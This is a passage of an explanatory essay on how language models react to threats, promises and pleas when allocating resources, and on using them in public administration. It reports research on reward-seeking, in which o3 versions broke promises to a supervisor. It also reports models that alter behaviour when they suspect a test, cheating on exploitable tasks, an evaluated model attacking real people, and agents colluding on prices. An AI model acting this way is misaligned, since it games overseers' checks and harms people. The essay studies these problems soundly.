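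Emotion and information are harder to separate in real pleas. "My children will be sleeping in the car on Friday" is an emotional appeal, but it also contains facts about the household, the deadline and the lack of anywhere else to go. Rewriting it as "family with children, housing ends Friday" removes some of the emotion, but also the detail about the car. Someone has to decide whether that detail is relevant before concluding that the model overreacted to it. Style may also carry information, since a hurried, disorganised letter could be a sign of a real emergency, while a polished one may only mean that the applicant had help.

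A model can also be too suspicious. GPT-4o answered 47% of science and maths exam questions correctly on its own and 54% after reading five honest opinions, so dismissing all advice would have lost that gain. The extraction game doesn't measure this kind of loss, and a holder that refused everybody would get a perfect score. Adding some fundraisers with real, checkable causes would let researchers count the good claims a model rejects as well as the bad ones it pays.

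## Why models respond to these cues

An applicant's plea can contain facts that ought to change an award. The threat of dismissal in the mayor experiment made most of the models' allocations more equal, even though it contained no facts about the townspeople. There are at least four possible explanations. The model may treat the threat as a sign of what its operator wants. It may imitate how people react to threats in its training text. Training may have taught it to give answers that people approve of or that score well. Or it may recognise the experiment and give the answer reported in the literature or the one the tester seems to expect.

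Several of these explanations could be true at once, even of the same model, but they have different consequences for an operator. If a model treats threats as instructions, a plain instruction will work just as well. If it imitates people who fear for their jobs, it may also yield to an outsider who makes a believable threat. If it is reacting to signs that it is being tested, its behaviour may change once the decisions are real.

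### Threats as information

The threat "If the spread is uneven, we will replace you" makes clear that the agency wants an even spread, even though it contains no order. A model that tries to do what its operator wants could act on that preference without giving the penalty any weight. The mayor experiment cannot rule this out, especially because its threat and promise both include an order to be fair.

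Models do make inferences of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. It then trained them on invented documents that gave one party a preference about coding style. The documents had roughly the same effect whichever party held the preference. One version, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned of a fictional EU law that required a certain style. It concluded in its written reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A mayor model could similarly conclude from a promised reward that the operator wants equal shares.

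The sponsored-flight experiments also support this explanation, because the operator's request seemed to influence the models more than the size of the commission did. The two appeals in the mayor experiment had a weaker effect, which fits the explanation less well, because an operator who praises fairness in the system prompt presumably wants fairness too.

### Imitation of people

Language models first learn by predicting text, and a lot of text describes people who obey their bosses to keep their jobs. In the mayor prompt, the model plays someone with a job, so when the prompt mentions dismissal, the most likely continuation may be one in which the mayor takes more care to be fair. This could happen whether or not anything in the model resembles fear.

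Some evidence for this comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), which tested incentives that a model has no obvious way to receive. Models played a game for points, and the prompt said that some choices would also bring pain or pleasure of varying intensity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made at least one trade-off that looks human. They mostly maximised points while the stated pain or pleasure was mild, then switched to avoiding the pain or seeking the pleasure once it passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at any intensity but tended to prefer points to pleasure, which looks more like a fixed rule than a trade-off.

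These results do not show that the models felt anything, which Keeling and colleagues treat as an open question, or establish what caused the behaviour. A prompt that describes severe pain also suggests that the pain matters more than the points, so a model that used the description only as information about the task might also switch from seeking points to avoiding pain at some threshold.

Other experiments are evidence that models do not closely imitate people. When Polachek and colleagues raised the stakes in the ultimatum game, only one of ten models steadily lowered its offers, as people had done.

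An experimenter could change the character a model plays to test whether it responds to threats by imitating human motives. A mayor who retires tomorrow, for example, has little reason to fear dismissal. If a threat of dismissal had the same effect on a model playing that mayor, imitation would be an unlikely cause.

### Rewards that never arrive

The model in the mayor experiment never receives the promised reward, and it is unclear what receiving it would mean. A reward promised in a prompt changes only the model's input text, whereas the rewards used in reinforcement learning, a form of training covered below, change the model's parameters. The promise can therefore affect the allocation only through what the model infers or predicts from the text.

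Like models, people act on promises before anyone pays them, but they learn which promises to trust. A model with no memory of earlier runs cannot learn that a particular operator never pays. It may still doubt the offer. Højmark and colleagues kept their invented preferences out of the prompt partly because they expected the model to doubt that the preferences were real.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources, and withholding it when developers notice dangerous behaviour. One argument for the proposal is that it would give AI systems more reason to trust later offers.

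An allocation experiment could include a small version of this. The operator might promise the mayor a visible benefit, such as a larger budget for retries, after every ten rounds of fair allocation, and deliver it in only half the runs. The feedback messages would have to list past promises and whether the operator kept them, because the mayor sees only the last three turns. If the promise lost its effect only in the runs where the operator broke it, the model would be treating it as an offer. If the effect stayed the same, the model was probably treating the promise as an instruction or as part of the story.

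### Training that rewards approval

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that checks answers or a second model that predicts what people would like. This training can leave a model with simple habits, such as favouring equal shares or agreeing with whoever is writing. Anthropic suspected a habit of agreeing with users when the model running its shop kept handing out discounts.

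A model may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want, so the researchers made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For a second copy, they swapped the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

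They ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

The late version had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any of the documents. Almost all of the change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model behave better. This is not entirely reassuring, because the model's honesty seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

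The researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. For these they compared the two copies in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often a copy uses a style when the grader prefers it and the other party does not, and p₂ is how often it uses that style when the preferences are reversed. A rate already near 0 or 1 has little room to move, which affects net pull. Log-odds reduce this problem. For the broken promises, the formula gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

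Four successive versions of o3 were run on 14 coding tests. On average, the gap in favour of the grader was larger in later versions than in earlier ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed much less, so a general increase in responsiveness to invented documents cannot fully explain the rise. The rise was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

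This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader's preferences than to its developer's. It is weaker evidence about allocation, because the tests involved code and the versions tested had no safety training. The released o3 was also one of the models whose allocations changed least when Shi and colleagues added a threat or a promise. Evidently, a model can tend to satisfy graders without being sensitive to threats about a fictional job.

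### Recognition of the test

The dictator game is so well known that a model may simply recall how people play it. Cook and colleagues found signs of this when they disguised the game as a currency trade. The mayor task has no equally famous result, but a model can still guess what the tester is looking for.

Recent models often consider that they might be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

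A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits found, in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. Searching the model's written reasoning would not fully answer that question, because models do not always mention this awareness, as Anthropic reports for the earlier Mythos 5.

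In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative. It also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with an exploitable flaw, so good behaviour in obvious traps may not extend to other work.

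If a model suspects a test in a share q of runs, the measured effect of a cue is

measured effect = q × effect when it suspects a test + (1 − q) × effect when it does not

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of runs (q = 0.96), and a threat raises fairness by 0.0125 in those runs and by 0.20 in the rest. The measured effect is 0.96 × 0.0125 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.02. An experimenter would conclude that the threat hardly matters, though it might matter a lot in real use. Analysing only the runs in which the model does not suspect a test would not help much, since a set of 63 runs would contain only two or three of them.

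Recognizing a test could also exaggerate an effect. A model acting as mayor may share the work more equally if it suspects a test of fairness, or ignore a threat if it suspects a test of resistance to threats. Højmark and colleagues print transcripts in which models call a grader's stated preference a trap and side with the other party. The threat itself may arouse suspicion, because real operators seldom threaten to dismiss their software.

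None of this makes bad behaviour in a test harmless. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, if a model takes a bribe in an allocation experiment, that should count as important evidence even if the model called the town fictional.

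Recognition seems less likely to explain the original mayor results than it would be to explain the results of a rerun today. The original models date from 2025, and the clearest evidence of recognition comes from models released in late 2026.

### A crossed experiment

To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the parts of the threat independently. The parts might read as follows.

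| Part | Wording when the target is fairness |
|---|---|
| Order | "Share the tasks equally." |
| Threat | "If the shares are unequal, you will lose your post." |
| Promise | "If the shares are equal, you will keep your post for another term." |
| Placebo penalty | "If the shares are unequal, the town hall clock will run one second slow." |

The placebo reveals as much about the wanted result as the threat does, but gives the mayor no reason to care.

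Each prompt would include or omit the order and add the threat, the promise, the placebo or nothing. The target would be either equal shares or the highest return. The text would come from either the operator, in the system prompt, or a townsperson, in a message. The system prompt would always state that townspeople have no authority over assignments.

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. Four contain no added text and are the same baseline, which leaves 29 distinct conditions. Based on the cost table in Shi and colleagues' paper, running all 29 on their ten models would have cost about $27,500 in 2025. Using several wordings of each part, spread over the 63 task sequences, would add almost nothing to the cost.

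Here are invented results for two models, as changes in fairness from the baseline when the operator asks for equal shares.

| Added text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Order | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Threat | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Placebo penalty | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Order and threat | +0.08 | +0.08 |

The published experiment tested only the combination in the last row, where the two models look identical. Model A is responding to information, because the threat adds only 0.01 when the order is already present, and the placebo threat of a slow clock works as well as the threat of dismissal. Model B is reacting to the penalty itself, as a person might. The threat adds 0.06 with or without the order, and the placebo has no effect.

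The other two factors help to identify habits left by training.

| Explanation | Placebo penalty | Highest return as the target | Text from a townsperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the operator's wishes | As strong as dismissal | As strong as fairness | Little effect |
| Imitation of people | No effect | As strong as fairness | Works if the threat is believable |
| Habit of giving approved answers | As strong as dismissal | Weaker than fairness | About as strong as from the operator |
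| Habit of agreeing | As strong as dismissal | As strong as fairness | About as strong as from the operator |

On average, the ten models' baseline allocations lie near the middle of the fairness scale. This leaves room for them to shift in either direction, which a fair comparison between the two targets requires.

Sixty-three runs per condition may be too few to classify a single model. Testing whether the order weakens the threat requires subtracting one effect from another, which would raise the standard error by a factor of about 1.4, from 0.029 to about 0.041 in the earlier worked example with nine wordings. Even if the order removed a threat effect of 0.08 entirely, the difference between the two effects would be only about two standard errors from zero.

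Test recognition does not appear in the table because it predicts no particular pattern. The experimenter could test for it by repeating some conditions with peralice's line about a benchmark at the start of the prompt. If the line changed the effect of the threat, recognition would be at least part of the cause. The placebo needs a similar check, because a penalty involving a clock is odd enough to suggest a test. A version that mentions that the clock runs one second slow, without connecting this to the allocation, would show the effect of the oddness alone.

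Reward-seeking would also be hard to identify from these prompts, because a model that expects its grader to reward obedience would behave like an obedient one. Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish the two. One copy of the mayor model would be trained on invented documents in which graders reward equal shares and operators want the highest return. Another copy would be trained on documents with those preferences swapped. Both would then run the same town without any cue. A reward-seeking mayor would share the work more equally after the first training than after the second, and an obedient one would do the reverse.

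## What the experiments mean for using models in public decisions

Governments give language models narrower jobs than the simulated mayor had. People kept the power to decide in the two best-documented cases, a procurement assistant in Albania and the cancellation of humanities grants in the United States. The Albanian government had at first promised that the assistant would decide, and the US government later argued in court that the software had sorted the grants.

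### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a talking avatar called Diella as a minister for public procurement, the state's purchases from private companies. Diella would award all public tenders and be immune to bribes and threats, according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025). The avatar's first speech to parliament, a week later, made the more modest claim that Diella was there to help people, not replace them (Associated Press, 2025).

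The avatar began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) develops and hosts it. The underlying technology comes from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026).

Rama later described a more limited role for Diella in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. At that point the government was only ready to start building the new procurement system. Diella would collect companies' records from more than 40 public registers and supervise technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions. A decree quoted in Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* also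 makes Rama formally responsible for the "virtual ministry".

The claim that Diella cannot be bribed is true only in the narrow sense that software has no use for cash. A threat in the system prompt changed the allocations of most models in the mayor experiment, and invented awards won sales from two small models in Microsoft's simulated market. It is hard to judge from outside whether Diella has similar weaknesses. In August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

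A bribe can also go to the people around the software. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's director, deputy director and other senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group, with kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes. As of August, none of the accused had been indicted, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Having a model immune to threats award the tenders would not prevent this kind of coercion, because it targets bidders.

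Kayser-Bril goes further and argues that such a system could make corruption safer for those who commit it. Whoever controls a model that nobody can audit could alter its code or training data to favour a bidder without leaving a trace. This argument is hypothetical, and the government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. But it shows why that promise matters more than the fact that the model has no use for money.

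### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In May 2026 a federal judge ruled the terminations unlawful. The ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes how two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used ChatGPT in terminating the grants.

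The agency's staff had already rated active grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects. One of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, then reviewed the grants the staff had marked "not applicable" to find more to cut. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required a reply of under 120 characters that began with yes or no and included an explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it.

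ChatGPT answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, a project to recover ancient Jewish texts with specialised imaging, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation for the plastics history described the industry's lobbying and ended with "#DEI".

The words "at all" in the prompt explain some of these results. Almost any project about people relates to diversity somehow, so a model that follows the prompt literally will often answer yes. The order of the reply may have made things worse. A model writes its answer from left to right, so unless it reasoned privately first, it chose "yes" before writing the explanation, and the explanation could not have informed that choice.

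The parties disputed who made the decisions. The other DOGE employee, Nate Cavanaugh, testified that agency heads had the final say (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*). McMahon found that DOGE officials had exercised decisive authority that no statute gave them. They also overrode recommendations from the agency's leaders, according to LCW's legal summary. The government argued that any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. The judge answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted on the SDNY Blog, and found that nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether its explanations made sense.

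ChatGPT did roughly what its user asked, and no outsider manipulated it. In the terms of the experiments, it was steerable as intended. A model that resisted every threat and plea would have produced much the same list.

Plans to use models for benefit claims also keep a person in charge. Gizmodo reported in September 2024 that Nevada intended to have a Google system read transcripts of unemployment-benefit appeals and recommend a decision, which a human referee would check. The value of that check depends on how often referees reject the recommendation, and any agency using such a system could publish that rate.

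### Whether operators should be able to steer the model

Models used in public administration need some sensitivity to prompts, because elected governments set priorities and officials are supposed to carry them out. If a model that allocates grants divided the budget the same way whatever its instructions were, its developer, whom voters can't remove, would in effect be setting the policy.

The objection is that the same sensitivity gives power to whoever writes the prompt, often without anybody else knowing. In the mayor experiment, adding 15 words to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness score by 0.22 and cut its return on investment by about a quarter. An employee could make such a change in a minute, though a legislature might debate one of that size for months. The public learned of the NEH's ChatGPT process from lawsuit documents that ASALH's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion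 for Summary Judgment* (2026) dates to March 2026, about eleven months after the cuts.

These positions are partly compatible, because the objection is mostly to secrecy and missing authority. A published prompt from an authorised official would answer much of it. Officials can even be easier to hold to account for a prompt than for their own judgement. The judge in the NEH case could quote the exact question Fox had asked about every grant, whereas an official who dislikes a subject doesn't have to write that down.

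The author of a prompt may not know how its wording affects the results, and publishing the prompt does not solve this. Fox did not know how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI". Similarly, an operator may not realise that some models approve fewer divisions when asked whether a share is "fair" than when asked whether it is "acceptable". So an agency should publish results from a few similar wordings alongside the prompt. If replacing "relate at all to" with "mainly concern" would halve the number of flagged grants, readers need to know that the choice of phrase is a policy decision.

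Shi and colleagues conclude that their results highlight the risks of using current models as "societal decision-makers". Their persuasion test only weakly supports this, because the operator was asking for fairness. The models' poor trade-off at baseline is a stronger reason for caution.

### Human officials as the comparison

Human decisions vary widely too. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombian applicants at the Miami immigration court won asylum 88% of the time before one judge and 5% of the time before another.

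If both judges had heard the same applicants, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them. A model that approves a claim with probability 0.9 gives different answers 18% of the time when asked twice. The Miami judges are an extreme pair, and their caseloads may not have been identical, but differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The Miami figures describe differences between decision-makers, while the model's 18% describes inconsistency within a single one. If one model replaced many officials, an applicant's result would no longer depend on which official they got, but every applicant would face the same bias. A harsh model would affect the whole country rather than one judge's cases, and there would be no colleagues' approval rates to reveal the problem by comparison.

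Models are easier to investigate than officials in one respect. An auditor can rerun a model on the same application without the applicant's emotional plea and see whether the award changes. Nobody can do that with an official, who remembers the first decision. The NEH case suggests that using a model carelessly is not always worse than what people do without one. Before the ChatGPT review, Fox had searched grant descriptions for terms such as "melting pot" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

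People may still judge a division more harshly when a machine makes it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 people in the UK and the US. In one, British participants rated how appropriate it was for a person, or a language model acting for that person, to split £10 in each of 11 ways. They could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating, so the ratings reflect what people believe others find appropriate.

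The model's offers got lower ratings than a person's. In the other experiment, an ultimatum game, participants thought it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human. They did not mind a machine rejecting an offer. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people apply different norms to machines that divide resources but are not opposed to machines enforcing fairness. That would be a reason to prefer Albania's newer plan, in which Diella supervises, to the original one, in which it awarded the contracts. But the machines in these experiments acted for one player with money at stake, so the results may not apply to a machine in a neutral office.

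### How the findings carry over to an office

Run-to-run variation is a problem for equal treatment because two people with identical borderline claims can get different answers from the same model. Chance is sometimes an acceptable way to choose between equal claims, as when a school announces a lottery for places and gives every applicant the same odds. Variation between a model's runs is different because no one chose the odds or announced that chance would play a part.

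The tests of defaults matter for the design of forms, because a number already entered, such as last year's award or a suggested price ceiling, can pull a model's decision towards it. Albania's plan includes price ceilings and files that the system fills in from public registers, so the order in which an evaluating model sees this information could affect its decision. In the experiments with pre-filled numbers, models had to answer without reasoning, and a model that reasons first may do better.

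Defaults also influence the official who reviews a model's recommendation. In the basket game, people were much more likely to choose a basket when it was the default. This suggests that a model's draft award will often become the final award, even when an official is free to change it. The default was usually a good choice, so the result doesn't show that people were careless.

Persuasion by claimants resembles lobbying, but claimants can test their arguments on a model far more often than on an official. A company that wants a contract could run a hundred versions of its bid through a copy of the model and submit the one that scored best. A phrase that works on one office's model may also work in every other office that uses the same model. Publishing the prompt helps guard against hidden power, but it also makes this kind of testing easier.

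Bidders may also use models. In a pricing simulation that Chen and colleagues describe, two GPT-4o agents repeatedly posted prices and could see only quantities and profits. When their prompts told them not to undermine profits, they drifted to the monopoly price or above it without communicating. Companies that let similar agents set their bids might overcharge the state even if nothing can influence the model that evaluates the bids.

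The simulated mayor differs from a public office in several ways, which do not all bias the results in the same direction.

- **Stakes.** The mayor hands out imaginary commissions. Larger sums in the ultimatum game changed most models' offers only slightly or inconsistently, but those sums were imaginary too. Nobody can infer from this how a model behaves when it has good reason to believe that a family's rent depends on the answer.
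- **Age.** The models in the persuasion test date from March to August 2025. Newer ones were harder to exploit in the shop simulations but sometimes treated other parties badly, so an agency should not assume that its current model is either better or worse.
- **Appeals.** The townspeople cannot object to an assignment, and real applicants usually can. Appeals work best for visible errors. Someone who receives a smaller award because they wrote plainly has no way of noticing, since they never see the larger one. Appeals can also be slow. The court's decision on the NEH grants came 13 months after the terminations.
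- **Audit.** Nobody inspects the mayor's choices. An agency that stored every prompt, reply and model version could rerun a sample of decisions with and without a suspected cue, which would make its model easier to study than the mayor. It would have to do this before the provider withdrew that version.

The townspeople also never speak to the mayor, so the benchmark does not test how the mayor responds when a recipient offers a bribe or makes a threat, which is the situation the Albanian government promised to eliminate.

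### Evidence for five safeguards

A public programme could set awards with a published formula and use the model as an adviser. A formula gives the same award for the same inputs, and applicants can check it. In the mayor benchmark, a rule of a few lines outscored all 20 models. That is encouraging but not decisive, because the benchmark's formula also determined what counted as a good result, and a real programme would have to agree on its goals first. A formula will also miss hardships that its designers never thought of, so the model could flag unusual cases for a person to review.

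The evidence for limiting a model to an advisory role, without other safeguards, is much weaker. ChatGPT was formally only an aid at the NEH, but its explanations still entered the process without meaningful review. Limiting a model to advice is a safeguard only if the official has the time, documents and authority to disagree. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications, so they had little basis for disagreeing.

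An agency could give a model a mathematical objective instead of asking it to be "fair". Cookson and colleagues' test supports this directly but narrowly, since stating the objective helped two of three 2024 models on small allocation tasks. An agency that can write down its objective exactly could often have ordinary software do the calculation instead.

**Repeated runs, with disagreements sent to a person.** This targets run noise, and its cost is easy to work out. Suppose the model considers each claim n times and a person takes over unless all the answers match. If the model approves a claim with probability p, the chance that a person sees it is

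1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability of approval | Sent to a person, three runs | Sent to a person, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 5% |

Suppose an office has 100,000 claims, of which 90% are clear (p = 0.99) and 10% are borderline (p = 0.7). With five runs per claim, staff would handle about 12,700. This seems a good use of staff time, because most of the borderline claims would reach a person and most of the clear ones would not.

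Running a model several times doesn't reveal errors that it makes every time. If ChatGPT consistently read "at all" as covering everything, five runs would have flagged the Uyghur study five times. Repeated runs also wouldn't reveal the effect of a persuasive letter that works every time. An office should also send a random sample of the unanimous decisions to a person, who should decide without seeing the model's answer. A second copy of the model is a poor substitute for that person. In Anthropic's shop, a supervisor running on the same model as the shopkeeper approved most requests for leniency.

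Before an applicant's plea is scored, one model could extract facts from it, such as household size and eviction date, so that the formula or a second model receives only those facts. This approach is consistent with Ko and colleagues' finding that rhetoric changed Qwen2.5 14B's answers to bias questions only when the passage did not give enough information to answer them. That evidence is indirect because their experiment did not include an extraction step. Persuasive writing could still influence the extraction, and extraction would not correct false claims.

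This safeguard can fail if the extraction leaves out details that matter. Something similar happened in the NEH case, where ChatGPT saw a brief description of each project instead of the application, and much of what made the projects worth funding was missing. Applicants should be able to see the extracted facts and correct them before anyone scores the claim, which would catch some omissions with little extra work.

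An agency could run a sample of cases with and without threats, suggested numbers and emotional pleas, then publish how much the model's decisions changed alongside the run-to-run variation. There is some evidence that small tests can be informative. Usman's short test predicted the results of a much longer one, although it missed some substantial effects. Because a model can easily be trained to pass a published test, the agency would need to keep some wordings secret and replace them regularly. It could also rerun past cases from the live system, which would be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

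### Chen's proposal for certification

Chen and colleagues propose a broader testing system based on experimental economics. An evaluator would have a model play games with known payoffs, vary the roles, beliefs and rewards, and estimate the preferences that best explain its choices. Developers could also use the same economic theory to generate training examples of what an agent with the desired preferences would do.

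In their trial, GPT-4o played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games in 50 sessions of 18 scenarios. The researchers estimated its "guilt", meaning its dislike of having more than the other player, at 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. Its dislike of having less was close to the human level. Unlike people, GPT-4o gave no detectable weight to choosing the action that would be best if everyone chose it.

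The guilt estimate for GPT-4o may summarise its choices well without showing that the model balances guilt against money. Its choices hardly responded to the payoffs, and a model that cooperates whatever the payoffs are can be rated as very guilt-averse.

Telling GPT-4o to play a selfish or principled character changed its average behaviour only modestly. Training on a few hundred examples had a larger effect, some of which extended to other tasks. After training on the principled character, the model's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on social-bias questions whose answers were in the text rose from 0.72 to 0.97. It still made up facts as often as before.

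The most useful part of the proposal for public offices is probably what Chen and colleagues call a deployment envelope. A certificate would cover one model version with a particular system prompt, set of tools, subject area and power to decide, and changing any of these would require a new test. An agency could not certify a cautious prompt and later add a sentence about dismissal without retesting. Fox's use of ChatGPT would have needed its own certificate.

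Other parts fit companies better. Developers that passed the tests would be presumed not negligent if their model later caused harm, unless somebody proved otherwise. A stricter version would require insurance. Neither the presumption nor the insurance would have helped the NEH's grantees much, because they won on constitutional grounds and because DOGE lacked authority.

The proposal also depends on models behaving the same way in tests and in use. Chen and colleagues compare software that recognises a test to the devices that let cars cheat on emissions checks, and would treat it as illegal evasion. To detect it, they suggest varying the payoffs and stories, and looking for models that play "fairly" regardless of the payoffs. Those checks would catch a model that simply plays fairly whenever it recognises a test, but not necessarily one that responds sensibly to payoffs whenever it suspects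 a test. Some models of late 2026 suspect a test nearly all the time.

No trial has yet shown that play in these games predicts how a model divides a public budget. Chen and colleagues say that a behavioural profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour beyond the games used to build it. For public administration, they suggest checking that a model applies rules consistently across identities and claims. An agency would also want to test the cues from the allocation experiments, because a model could treat every identity alike and still give more to applicants who write more moving letters.

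### Legal duties

In the NEH ruling, McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that they exceeded DOGE's authority. LCW reports that the court permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations. Under existing law, a US agency that uses a model therefore remains responsible for the criteria it applies and must have the authority to apply them.

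The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Such systems must keep logs and allow effective human oversight, and overseers must be made aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on the output. Public bodies must also assess how a system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

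The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

The benefits category covers only people who need essential assistance, so a company bidding for a road contract falls outside it, and a scholar applying for a humanities grant probably does too. Neither of the two main cases here would clearly qualify, even if Albania were already in the EU.

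Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The restriction can still apply when a person signs off on the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A benefits office whose staff almost always accept a model's recommendation could face the same argument.
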